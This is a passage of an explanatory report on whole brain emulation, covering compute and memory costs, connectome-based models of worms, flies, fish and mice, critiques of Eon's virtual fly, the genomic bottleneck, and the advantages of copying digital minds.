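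| The same, with about 100 chemical concentrations in even smaller compartments | 10^25 | 1,000 petabytes | Sandberg and Bostrom |

Sandberg and Bostrom's list goes up to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a model that follows single molecules. The estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues is about 700 times lower than the 2008 figure for electrical activity, mainly because they divide each neuron into far fewer compartments. They use five per neuron as an illustration and say realistic models might need hundreds. Their model lets synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after heavy use but leaves out long-term plasticity, so it describes a frozen emulation.

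The estimate at the top of the table comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who asked in 2020 how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does by any method, not just emulation. A pocket calculator can multiply better than a mathematician without modelling any neurons, and a program with all of a person's abilities might likewise need much less computing than a model of that person's cells. Carlsmith's number is therefore a guide to the hardware that human-level AI might need, but a program that ran on so little computing power would probably not be an emulation.

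Sandberg and Bostrom also predicted when hardware would become affordable. Extrapolating from supercomputers, they expected $1 million to buy enough speed for the simpler spiking model by 2019. Extrapolating from the slower trend in ordinary computers gave a date of 2042. The supercomputer forecast was much too optimistic. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, reaches 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and machines of its kind typically cost about $600 million.

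Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computing power required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the simpler spiking model requires.

### The cost of an hour of emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* turns the five-compartment model into a price. The model divides each second into 10,000 steps. Updating a synapse takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second, and updating a neuron takes 3.45 million a second. For 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the total is

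(1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4) + (8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of this. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on this kind of work, so the arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 chips. The H100 is about 15 times faster at the large matrix multiplications that AI models use. Zanichelli and colleagues rely on that higher speed when they suggest that a cluster of 100,000 such chips could run a human brain, but a brain model can't reach it because its updates are scattered.

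Moving the data would be an even bigger problem. Each synapse has about 16 bytes of stored state, and reading the state of every synapse 10,000 times a second would take around 9 million chips. Most of that work would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second and little happens at its synapses in between. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how its state has changed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike. If neurons fire once a second on average, the work for synapses falls 800-fold. The neurons themselves still need constant updating, so the total falls only about 44-fold, and communication between chips offsets part of that saving. The post's final estimate is a reduction of about 25-fold.

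It then adds long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the arithmetic, and switches to less precise numbers, which doubles the speed of each chip. On these assumptions the arithmetic would need about 9,000 chips. (The post gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the benefit of lower precision twice.)

The limit is then memory, because the computer has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even while the synapse is idle. With plasticity included, this takes about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 with less precise numbers, and an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. But the post's main estimate is 20,000 chips, which together hold 1.6 petabytes. The model would fit only if programmers compressed it, mostly by deleting its weakest synapses, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work afterwards. The table shows how compression changes the cost at a rental price of $2 per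 chip per hour.

| Memory needed | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 petabytes (compressed) | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |

The post's range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so without compression the cost could exceed even its pessimistic case. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number required. About 12,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each, could store 3.5 petabytes, although each chip also costs more to rent.

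An emulation on 20,000 chips could run at up to about five times human speed. All the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At normal speed, each step lasts 100 microseconds, and updating the neurons takes about 11 of them. At five times normal speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for exchanging spikes. At ten times, it lasts only 10, which is too short even to update the neurons. Adding chips would give each one less to do, but a message takes about a microsecond to travel across the network and back, so a speed-up of 100 times would leave no time for calculation. At five times human speed, $40,000 buys five hours of thought at $8,000 an hour, still far more than most experts charge.

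Few emulations could run at once. The post uses a forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, that would be enough for 2,000 emulations at the first date and 5,000 at the second, if nobody used the chips for anything else. One per cent of the chips would run 20 and then 50. If each emulation needed 62,500 chips, the entire supply would run 640 and then 1,600. These counts are rough, because such forecasts usually compare chips by speed, whereas an emulation needs memory.

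### What could change the estimate

The computing an emulation needs depends mostly on its level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply that tracking 100 chemical concentrations throughout every cell would take about 700,000 times as much computing as the five-compartment model. A more modest increase, from five compartments per neuron to 500, would multiply the total by nearly 100 in an event-driven program, where synapses need little computing and most of the work goes into neurons.

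The number of synapses is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the upper end would require about six times as much memory as the post assumes. The event-driven savings could be smaller too, because they shrink when neurons fire often, and the method has been tested at high speed only on networks that fit on a single chip.

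Better software could lower the cost just as much. If a simpler network could learn to imitate parts of the brain accurately, the whole emulation might need closer to Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the post's central estimate. But it would be hard to check that such a network still behaved like the original person over months or years, and training it might require running the full emulation for a long time first.

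Hardware progress will help less than past gains in computing speed suggest. Every two years, peak chip speed has roughly tripled, but the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips only 1.4-fold. El Capitan performs about 42,000 times as many operations per second as the leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would be just enough for one uncompressed emulation. Chips that imitate neurons directly avoid some of these bottlenecks, but the largest such system, Intel's Hala Point, handles 128 billion synapses, so emulating a human brain would take more than 1,300 such systems.

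### The largest simulations so far

Two research groups have run models with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. The model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran 578 times slower than real time on nearly 83,000 processors of the K supercomputer.

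A team at Fudan University in China later simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take around ten hours at the slowest speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one member's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The chips had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 0.22 petabytes in total, which is a twelfth of what the five-compartment model needs even without long-term plasticity.

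Both teams simulated neurons with no internal structure. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model that includes the internal structure of each neuron. Researchers used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate the whole cortex of a resting mouse this way.

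## What models built from brain wiring have reproduced

The human-sized simulations used estimated wiring, so they can't show how much of a brain's function a model can recover from a real connectome. Researchers can study that only in animals whose brains are small enough to map. So far, models built from mapped wiring have predicted some fly circuits well but the worm's activity poorly, and no whole-brain model learns as the animal does.

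### Signals in the worm

The 1986 map of *C. elegans* contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from nerves to muscles. Researchers pieced it together from several animals, and other teams have since mapped about ten more. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on emulating small animals, argues in the McGovern Institute's article that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information, because no one has emulated the worm in the years since the 1986 map.

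The long failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because modellers also lacked most other kinds of data. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer the rest from other species, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A better test is to compare predictions from the wiring with how signals travel in living worms.

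In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how stimulating one neuron affects others across most of the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

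They then built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene expression to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They stimulated each model neuron and let the signal spread along every route. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in real worms. But across all pairs, the predictions had an R² below zero, so they were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response.

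Wrong guesses about the strength of connections could explain such a result, so Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that release very few neuropeptides. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better, and 53 pairs of neurons that had communicated in normal worms no longer did. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, yet in normal worms it activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent. Electron microscope images don't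 show this "wireless" network, but *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offers a draft map of it, compiled from gene expression and from tests of which peptides bind to which receptors.

The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the added genes made them sluggish even when free, with an average speed of 0.02 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. The model's assumptions about timing might also be wrong. And peptides may matter more in a worm than in a larger animal, because they have a shorter distance to drift. But the measured signals predicted which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms better than the connectome model did, even though the team had not used that activity to build the atlas.

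Other modellers have given the worm a body. In OpenWorm's simulation, neurons drive the muscles but the body sends no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with basic sensory integration and a realistic zigzag crawl. *From small brains to smart machines* describes the design of a worm model of this kind, which reproduces the shapes and connections of the neurons, links their activity to muscle contraction in a soft body, and places the body in a simulated environment. Realistic crawling is encouraging, but it is a much less demanding test than matching 23,433 measured responses, because many different networks could make a worm crawl.

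### A fly brain with one fitted number

The most impressive results come from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using little more than the connectome. The model works as follows:

1. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same settings. It rests at −52 millivolts and spikes at −45.
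2. When a neuron spikes, the signal reaches its partners 1.8 milliseconds later. The effect on each partner is proportional to the number of synapses between the two.
3. The neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Acetylcholine excites, while GABA and glutamate inhibit.
4. One constant, 0.275 millivolts per synapse, sets the strength of every connection in the brain.

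In equations, each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming drive g:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Each arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to the drive, g, for every synapse between the two neurons, or subtracts that amount if the sender is inhibitory. The drive then fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly. Solving the equations shows that a resting neuron will spike if signals arrive at about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or at fewer synapses several times in quick succession.

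Shiu and colleagues took all the other settings from earlier work on flies and fitted only the constant. They chose its value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through.

The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the constant had been tuned to produce this response with it. The predictions about other neurons are better evidence. The team checked them against results from its earlier experiments and in flies whose neurons it could switch on or off with light.

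| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to take part in feeding respond to sugar? | 10 of 10 |
| Does activating each of these ten extend the proboscis? | 8 of 10 |
| Which of the five that flies need for feeding on sugar does the model also need? | 3 of 5 |
| Does activating each of 106 cell types in the feeding region extend the proboscis? | 101 of 106 |
| Does silencing six neurons that the model needs reduce the response to water? | 5 of 6 |
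| Does silencing five that it does not need leave the response unchanged? | 4 of 5 |

In the largest test, the model scored 95%, but always predicting "no" would have scored 87%, because only 14 of the 106 cell types made flies extend the proboscis. The model's positive predictions are more informative than its overall score. It picked out 11 cell types and was right about 10 of them, but it missed the other four that triggered the response.

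The model also predicted things that nobody knew. It predicted that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would suppress feeding, although they had seemed to attract flies to mild salt. Experiments confirmed this and a second prediction, that these neurons, unlike bitter-sensing ones, would be too weak to stop a fly from feeding on very sweet liquid. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both do. This is apparently because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the cell. Recordings from flies confirmed which group activates it.

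The model was wrong about Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that appears to trigger feeding by silencing another inhibitor. This is probably because every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, a kind of signalling the model leaves out. When the team disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The worm atlas revealed the same kind of omission. The results also depended on which transmitters the modellers treated as inhibitory. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

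Wiring worked much better as a predictor in the fly than in the worm, partly because the two teams set themselves different tasks. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's whole head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied fly reflexes, and they warn that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Most worm neurons also seem not to spike. The fly results therefore show that a connectome can reveal which cells take part in an innate reflex, but not that it can reproduce the activity of a whole brain.

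Another approach takes the wiring from the connectome and uses training to fill in the unknown values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of visual neuron this way in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, and the model's activity matched recordings from dozens of experiments. The method requires knowing what the circuit is for, which in this case was detecting motion. The MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to extend such work to the whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

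### Eon's virtual fly and the 91% figure

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly has "91% behavior accuracy".

That number comes from the 2024 model, which had no body. Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of its predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. The test of 106 cell types supplied most of these predictions. Without it, the accuracy was 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58. The 91% figure measures how often the model was right about which neurons respond to, trigger or block particular signals, not how often the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. Eon's launch text, which Human Progress' *The First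 Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints, gives the earlier model's accuracy as 95%, which probably refers to the 101 correct answers out of 106 in the cell-type test.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a brain model controls a simulated fly's body. Touching virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control turning, another controls forward speed, others start grooming, and one called MN9 starts feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, convert these commands into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

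Much of the simulated fly's behaviour comes from the controllers. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. About 15,000 more in its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn those commands into coordinated steps. Eon's program uses a handful of the command neurons and none of the nerve cord neurons. The company chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It also describes the activity in the simulated fly's visual system as "decorative", because that activity has little effect on behaviour.

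*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the entire brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga similarly says that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the simulation is not a full copy of a fly and prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

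Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The team then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The fly body walked very realistically. All the learning took place in the added network, and the team argues that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

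The criticism only partly applies to Eon's fly. Its brain model comes from the right species, and its sensory signals enter through the correct taste and touch neurons. The link from taste to feeding had already passed tests that random wiring failed, but those results date from 2024. Good walking adds no evidence about the brain model when separately trained controllers produce the walking.

The brain model also falls slightly short of a minimal brain emulation. The fly's complete connectome has 139,255 neurons, and the 127,400 in the 2024 version make up 91% of that total. This passes the 90% threshold for a whole brain but not the stricter 95% one. The model's neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit, so it hardly has the required diversity of cell types.

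### The male fly connectome

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, describe the male fly map that Janelia and Google released in September 2026. The map includes the nerve cord, so it supplies much of the wiring that Eon lacked. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report 125 million synaptic connections. Modellers can now follow a signal from the sense organs through the brain to the motor neurons that leave the nerve cord. They still have to work out how those neurons move the muscles, because the map does not include the rest of the body.

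After the release, people posted many online videos in which the fly's brain appeared to play *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* video said the system was overtrained on one song and could not play others. It made little use of what the virtual fly saw, so it had largely memorised a sequence of movements. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome, but that network could learn the game without the connectome. Some used backpropagation to change the connectome's own connection strengths until it played well, so the finished network reflects its training on the game more than the fly it came from.

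A genuine loop would keep the wiring intact, feed the game's images in through the neurons of the fly's eye, and read movements from its motor neurons. Mineault considers this an unsolved research problem.

### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch activity throughout a living fish's brain. *ZAPBench* (2025) presents a benchmark based on one such recording, in which a microscope tracked individual neurons across a larva's brain for hours while the fish saw various patterns. Programs compete to predict each neuron's activity from the earlier part of the recording.

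A program can do well at this without emulating anything. Ordinary artificial neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, with no information about wiring, could forecast the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Modellers will learn more about emulation from the benchmark when they can compare forecasts made with and without the fish's wiring. That requires a connectome from the same fish whose activity was recorded. Modellers have mostly had to combine the wiring of one animal with the activity of others, but Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset combining whole-brain activity and structure from one larva.

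Such paired data matter because wiring alone often doesn't determine activity. If two neurons excite each other and both have low thresholds, a single spike can bounce back and forth between them indefinitely, but with the same connectome and high thresholds, the spike dies out at once. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this in larger networks in 2025. As *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises their theory, one wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but recording a small subset of the neurons can be enough to determine which is right.

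This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain. But the theory concerns simplified networks whose wiring the modeller knows exactly. If important signals travel outside the wiring, as they do in the worm, the modeller may also need many more recordings or a molecular map.

Researchers cannot yet test the idea on a whole mouse brain. For the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described earlier, they have both the wiring and the recorded activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. Networks that start from this wiring perform better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. This suggests the cortex's layout is useful for computing, but the networks were brain-inspired AI and did not reproduce what that particular mouse saw or remembered.

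### Why learning is the largest gap

The connection strengths in Shiu's fly model are fixed, as they are in Eon's fly, which uses the same brain model. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. Even a worm with 300 neurons can learn that a smell means food, but OpenWorm's simulation of the worm has not yet reproduced this.

Plasticity that acts over hours or years is much harder to observe than plasticity that lasts a few seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even the longest brain recordings in any species cover less than a hundredth of the animal's lifespan.

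A connectome can't show which plasticity rules govern how a brain's connections change, because different histories can produce the same connections. Suppose a scan shows a strong connection from a neuron that detects an odour to one that makes the fly retreat. The connection might have strengthened after one bad experience yesterday or gradually over a week, or it might have been strong since the fly hatched. All three histories fit the scan, but they imply different plasticity rules, and models with different rules would react differently to the fly's next bad experience.

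Researchers could instead compare many animals, scanning some before training, some an hour afterwards and some the next day. This should work best in worms and flies, whose wiring varies little between individuals. In mammals, differences between individuals could easily hide the effect of the training. Researchers could also combine a connectome with what physiologists already know about one circuit. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that did this in the elephantnose fish, for a part of the hindbrain that predicts incoming sensations. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But it covers only one circuit, and an emulation would need learning rules for every kind of plastic synapse.

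The gap probably matters more for mammals than for flies. Mineault notes that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. Feeding and grooming are innate in flies, so a synapse count multiplied by one constant could be enough to identify the cells involved. A lawyer's knowledge of contracts may depend on fine differences in strength between synapses that look alike, and a model with one constant for the whole brain would lose those differences.

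### Testing a model against an animal's memories

Zanichelli and colleagues want models tested on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predicting activity. Randi and colleagues' atlas already makes it possible to test responses to disturbances in the worm, because researchers can stimulate each neuron in a model and compare the results with the measured responses. But a model of a typical worm could pass, because the atlas averages over many individuals. Testing the stronger claim that a scan can preserve what one animal has learned requires a test in which individuals differ.

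For example, researchers could train 20 flies, each to avoid either odour A or odour B, with a coin toss deciding which. They would confirm that each fly had learned, then scan its brain and give the scan to modellers who did not know the result of the toss. The modellers would build an emulation of each fly and let it choose between the odours. Guessing would give the right answer for 10 flies on average, and for 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

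The experiment would also need controls. If a program could identify the odour from the scan without running the model, the scan would contain the memory, but the emulation would have added nothing. The modellers would therefore have to fix their methods before seeing the scans, and the emulation would also have to predict other behaviour, such as how strongly each fly preferred one odour or how it reacted to a mixture it had never met. Replacing one fly's synaptic strengths with another's should change the emulation's choice to that of the second fly. If it did not, the choice must have come from the controllers or another part of the program.

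Testing whether the emulations could still learn would be harder, because the original flies would be dead. Researchers could instead take living flies with the same training history and reverse the training for both groups, pairing the shock with the odour that had been safe. If living flies usually switched to avoiding that odour after five trials, say, most of the emulations should switch after about five as well. A frozen emulation, unable to learn, could pass the memory test but would keep avoiding the odour first paired with the shock, however often researchers tried to retrain it.

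## Copying a mind together with what it has learned

If the fly experiment worked, the modellers could run one fly's emulation on two computers. Both emulations would remember to avoid the same odour, although only the original fly had received the shocks.

The general advantage of copying a mind is that the copy starts with every memory, skill and habit that the original's connections or weights held at the time of copying. A newborn human's starting state depends on genes and conditions in the womb, and it includes nothing that the parents learned at school or at work.

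Copying a mind together with what it has learned requires reading out the learned state and running it on another machine that responds to it as the original hardware did. Trained AI meets the second requirement, since the same weights give almost the same outputs on any suitable chip.

In the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines digital copies of people who at first think just like the originals but diverge as their experiences differ. A copied contract lawyer would remember the cases the original had handled before the copying, but not those the original took on afterwards.

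Other ways of passing on ability all transfer less.

| Method | What the newcomer receives | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic inheritance | Rules for growing a brain | Everything the parents learned |
| Teaching | Whatever the teacher can explain or demonstrate | Practice, and skills that are hard to put into words |
| Distillation | Abilities that show in the teacher's outputs | Anything those outputs never revealed |
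| Exact copying | The full learned state | Only what happens after the copying |

### The genomic bottleneck

Genes can pass on a lot of ability. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning* that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inborn wiring rather than clever learning.

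But a genome is far too small to list the connections of a large brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters and so holds two bits, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits in total, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. Naming the target of a single synapse among 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11) ≈ 37 bits. A list of 10^14 synapses would therefore take

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

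which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts it at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly too high on these figures, but the list also leaves out the strength of each synapse.

The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to list every connection among its 302 neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the genome can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a complete table of which neurons connect to which needs only about 9 × 10^4. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so it must instead supply rules for growing connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, would wire up a grid of any size. Growth under such rules involves some chance, as *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes, so the same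 genome never builds exactly the same brain twice.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability could pass through an artificial bottleneck. They trained a large network on a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and used a much smaller network as its genome. The small network took labels for any two neurons in the large one and produced the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, then restarted the large network from the small one's approximation. For the digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. The table shows how well the large network then did before any further training. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

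| Task | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The networks had a head start but did not learn any faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as a network that had reached the same accuracy from random weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a later version of the method in which the artificial genome gives a range of likely strengths for each connection, which is closer to how brains develop. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that heavily compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones on two other tasks.

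The highest compression that Shuvaev and colleagues reached without much loss was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, far below the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need. But their method should compress large networks more than small ones, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

In each cycle, the team also fed the trained weights back into the artificial genome, so each generation inherited what the last one had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Passing the bar exam does not change a lawyer's genes. Evolution can build useful behaviour into a genome over many generations by favouring the animals that survive, but it cannot pass on what one animal learns. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species with tighter bottlenecks will depend more on learning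 after birth, which fits the long human childhood.

### Why human knowledge dies with the brain

People have to pass what they learn to the next generation in some other way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explains why this is slow, using an idea he calls mortal computation. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that the same program runs the same way on all of them, but this takes a lot of energy. An analogue machine could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of its components, but what it learned would depend on those quirks.

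Suppose a component that should double its input multiplies it by 1.8 in one machine and by 2.3 in another. Training on the first machine will find connection strengths that compensate for the shortfall, but those strengths will give wrong answers on the second, so the knowledge is lost when the first machine fails. Brains seem to work like this. *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, Stellar Moments' notes on one of Hinton's lectures, reports him as saying that one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else.

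Whole-brain emulation is an attempt to free a mind from this limitation after it has learned. The scan must capture the quirks of the neurons as well as the strengths of their connections. Running the result on digital chips would sacrifice the brain's energy efficiency. A brain uses about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, would use up to 14 megawatts.

A mortal computer can still pass on knowledge if a younger one learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". AI developers use a faster version, distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher model. The teacher can output a probability for every possible next word, which gives the student more information than the one word a human teacher would say. Distillation also works between models of different sizes, so developers use it to make cheaper models. But the student learns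 only from the outputs it is trained on. If none of the training questions concern maritime insurance, the student may learn little about it, however well the teacher can answer questions on the subject.

### How long each transfer takes

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to the lecture notes in Stellar Moments' *Hinton Living with Alien Beings*. If a teacher speaks one sentence every five seconds, the student receives 20 bits a second. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, he puts a human life at about two billion seconds. Someone who listened that whole time would receive about 4 × 10^10 bits, or 5 gigabytes.

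In the same interview, Hinton says the largest AI models have about a trillion connections. At one byte each, their weights would fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The table compares how long it would take to send this much data by speech and over a 100-gigabit-per-second network link. It also includes a 3-petabyte emulation, which falls within the 1.6 to 5 petabytes given earlier for a human brain.

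| What is sent | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A terabyte of weights | 20 bits a second | 12,700 years |
| A terabyte of weights | 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| A 3-petabyte emulation | 100 gigabits a second | 2.8 days |

With a hundred such links, the emulation would take 40 minutes.

The link is five billion times faster than speech. Hinton put digital minds' advantage in sharing information at billions of times in one lecture, and at millions in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. All these ratios exaggerate the difference in useful knowledge. A student can already work out much of what a sentence implies, so a teacher doesn't have to transmit the contents of a whole brain. Many of the bits in a network's weights are also redundant, which is why Shuvaev and colleagues could discard so many of them with so little loss in performance.

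Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimates that producing a competent human worker takes nine months of pregnancy followed by close to two or even three decades, depending on the work. He cites an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. A copy of a competent digital worker would be ready in minutes or days.

### Sotala's list of digital advantages

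Copying is one of many advantages that Sotala lists for digital minds, by which he means both uploads and artificial intelligences.

| Group | Possible advantages over humans |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster thought, more trains of thought at once, more memory |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new mental modules, motivation that the mind can adjust |
| Cooperation | Copying, shared goals, clearer communication, transfer of single skills |
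| Escape from human handicaps | Fewer biases, including those that come from wanting to persuade others |

Some of these advantages would add up even if they were small. A mind that runs 10% faster than a rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. Other advantages would combine with copying. For example, an employer could save an upload while it was rested and motivated, and return to that saved state whenever the running copy grew tired.

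Sotala notes that nearly all advantages other than hardware and copying depend on how easily someone can modify the mind. An engineer who wanted to remove a bias from an emulation would have to find its cause among trillions of synapses, but could copy the emulation just by copying a file. Copying is therefore the advantage most likely to be available from the start, while people still understand little about how the mind works.

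Transferring a single skill is hard because someone has to know which part of the mind to copy. Shuvaev and colleagues copied parts of a network trained on photographs into a new network that had to read house numbers. Copying the first two layers, which detect simple visual features, helped the new network learn, but copying the last two made it learn more slowly than a network with random weights. Copying the whole network avoids having to choose, and in this case it worked best.

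### Paying for an education once

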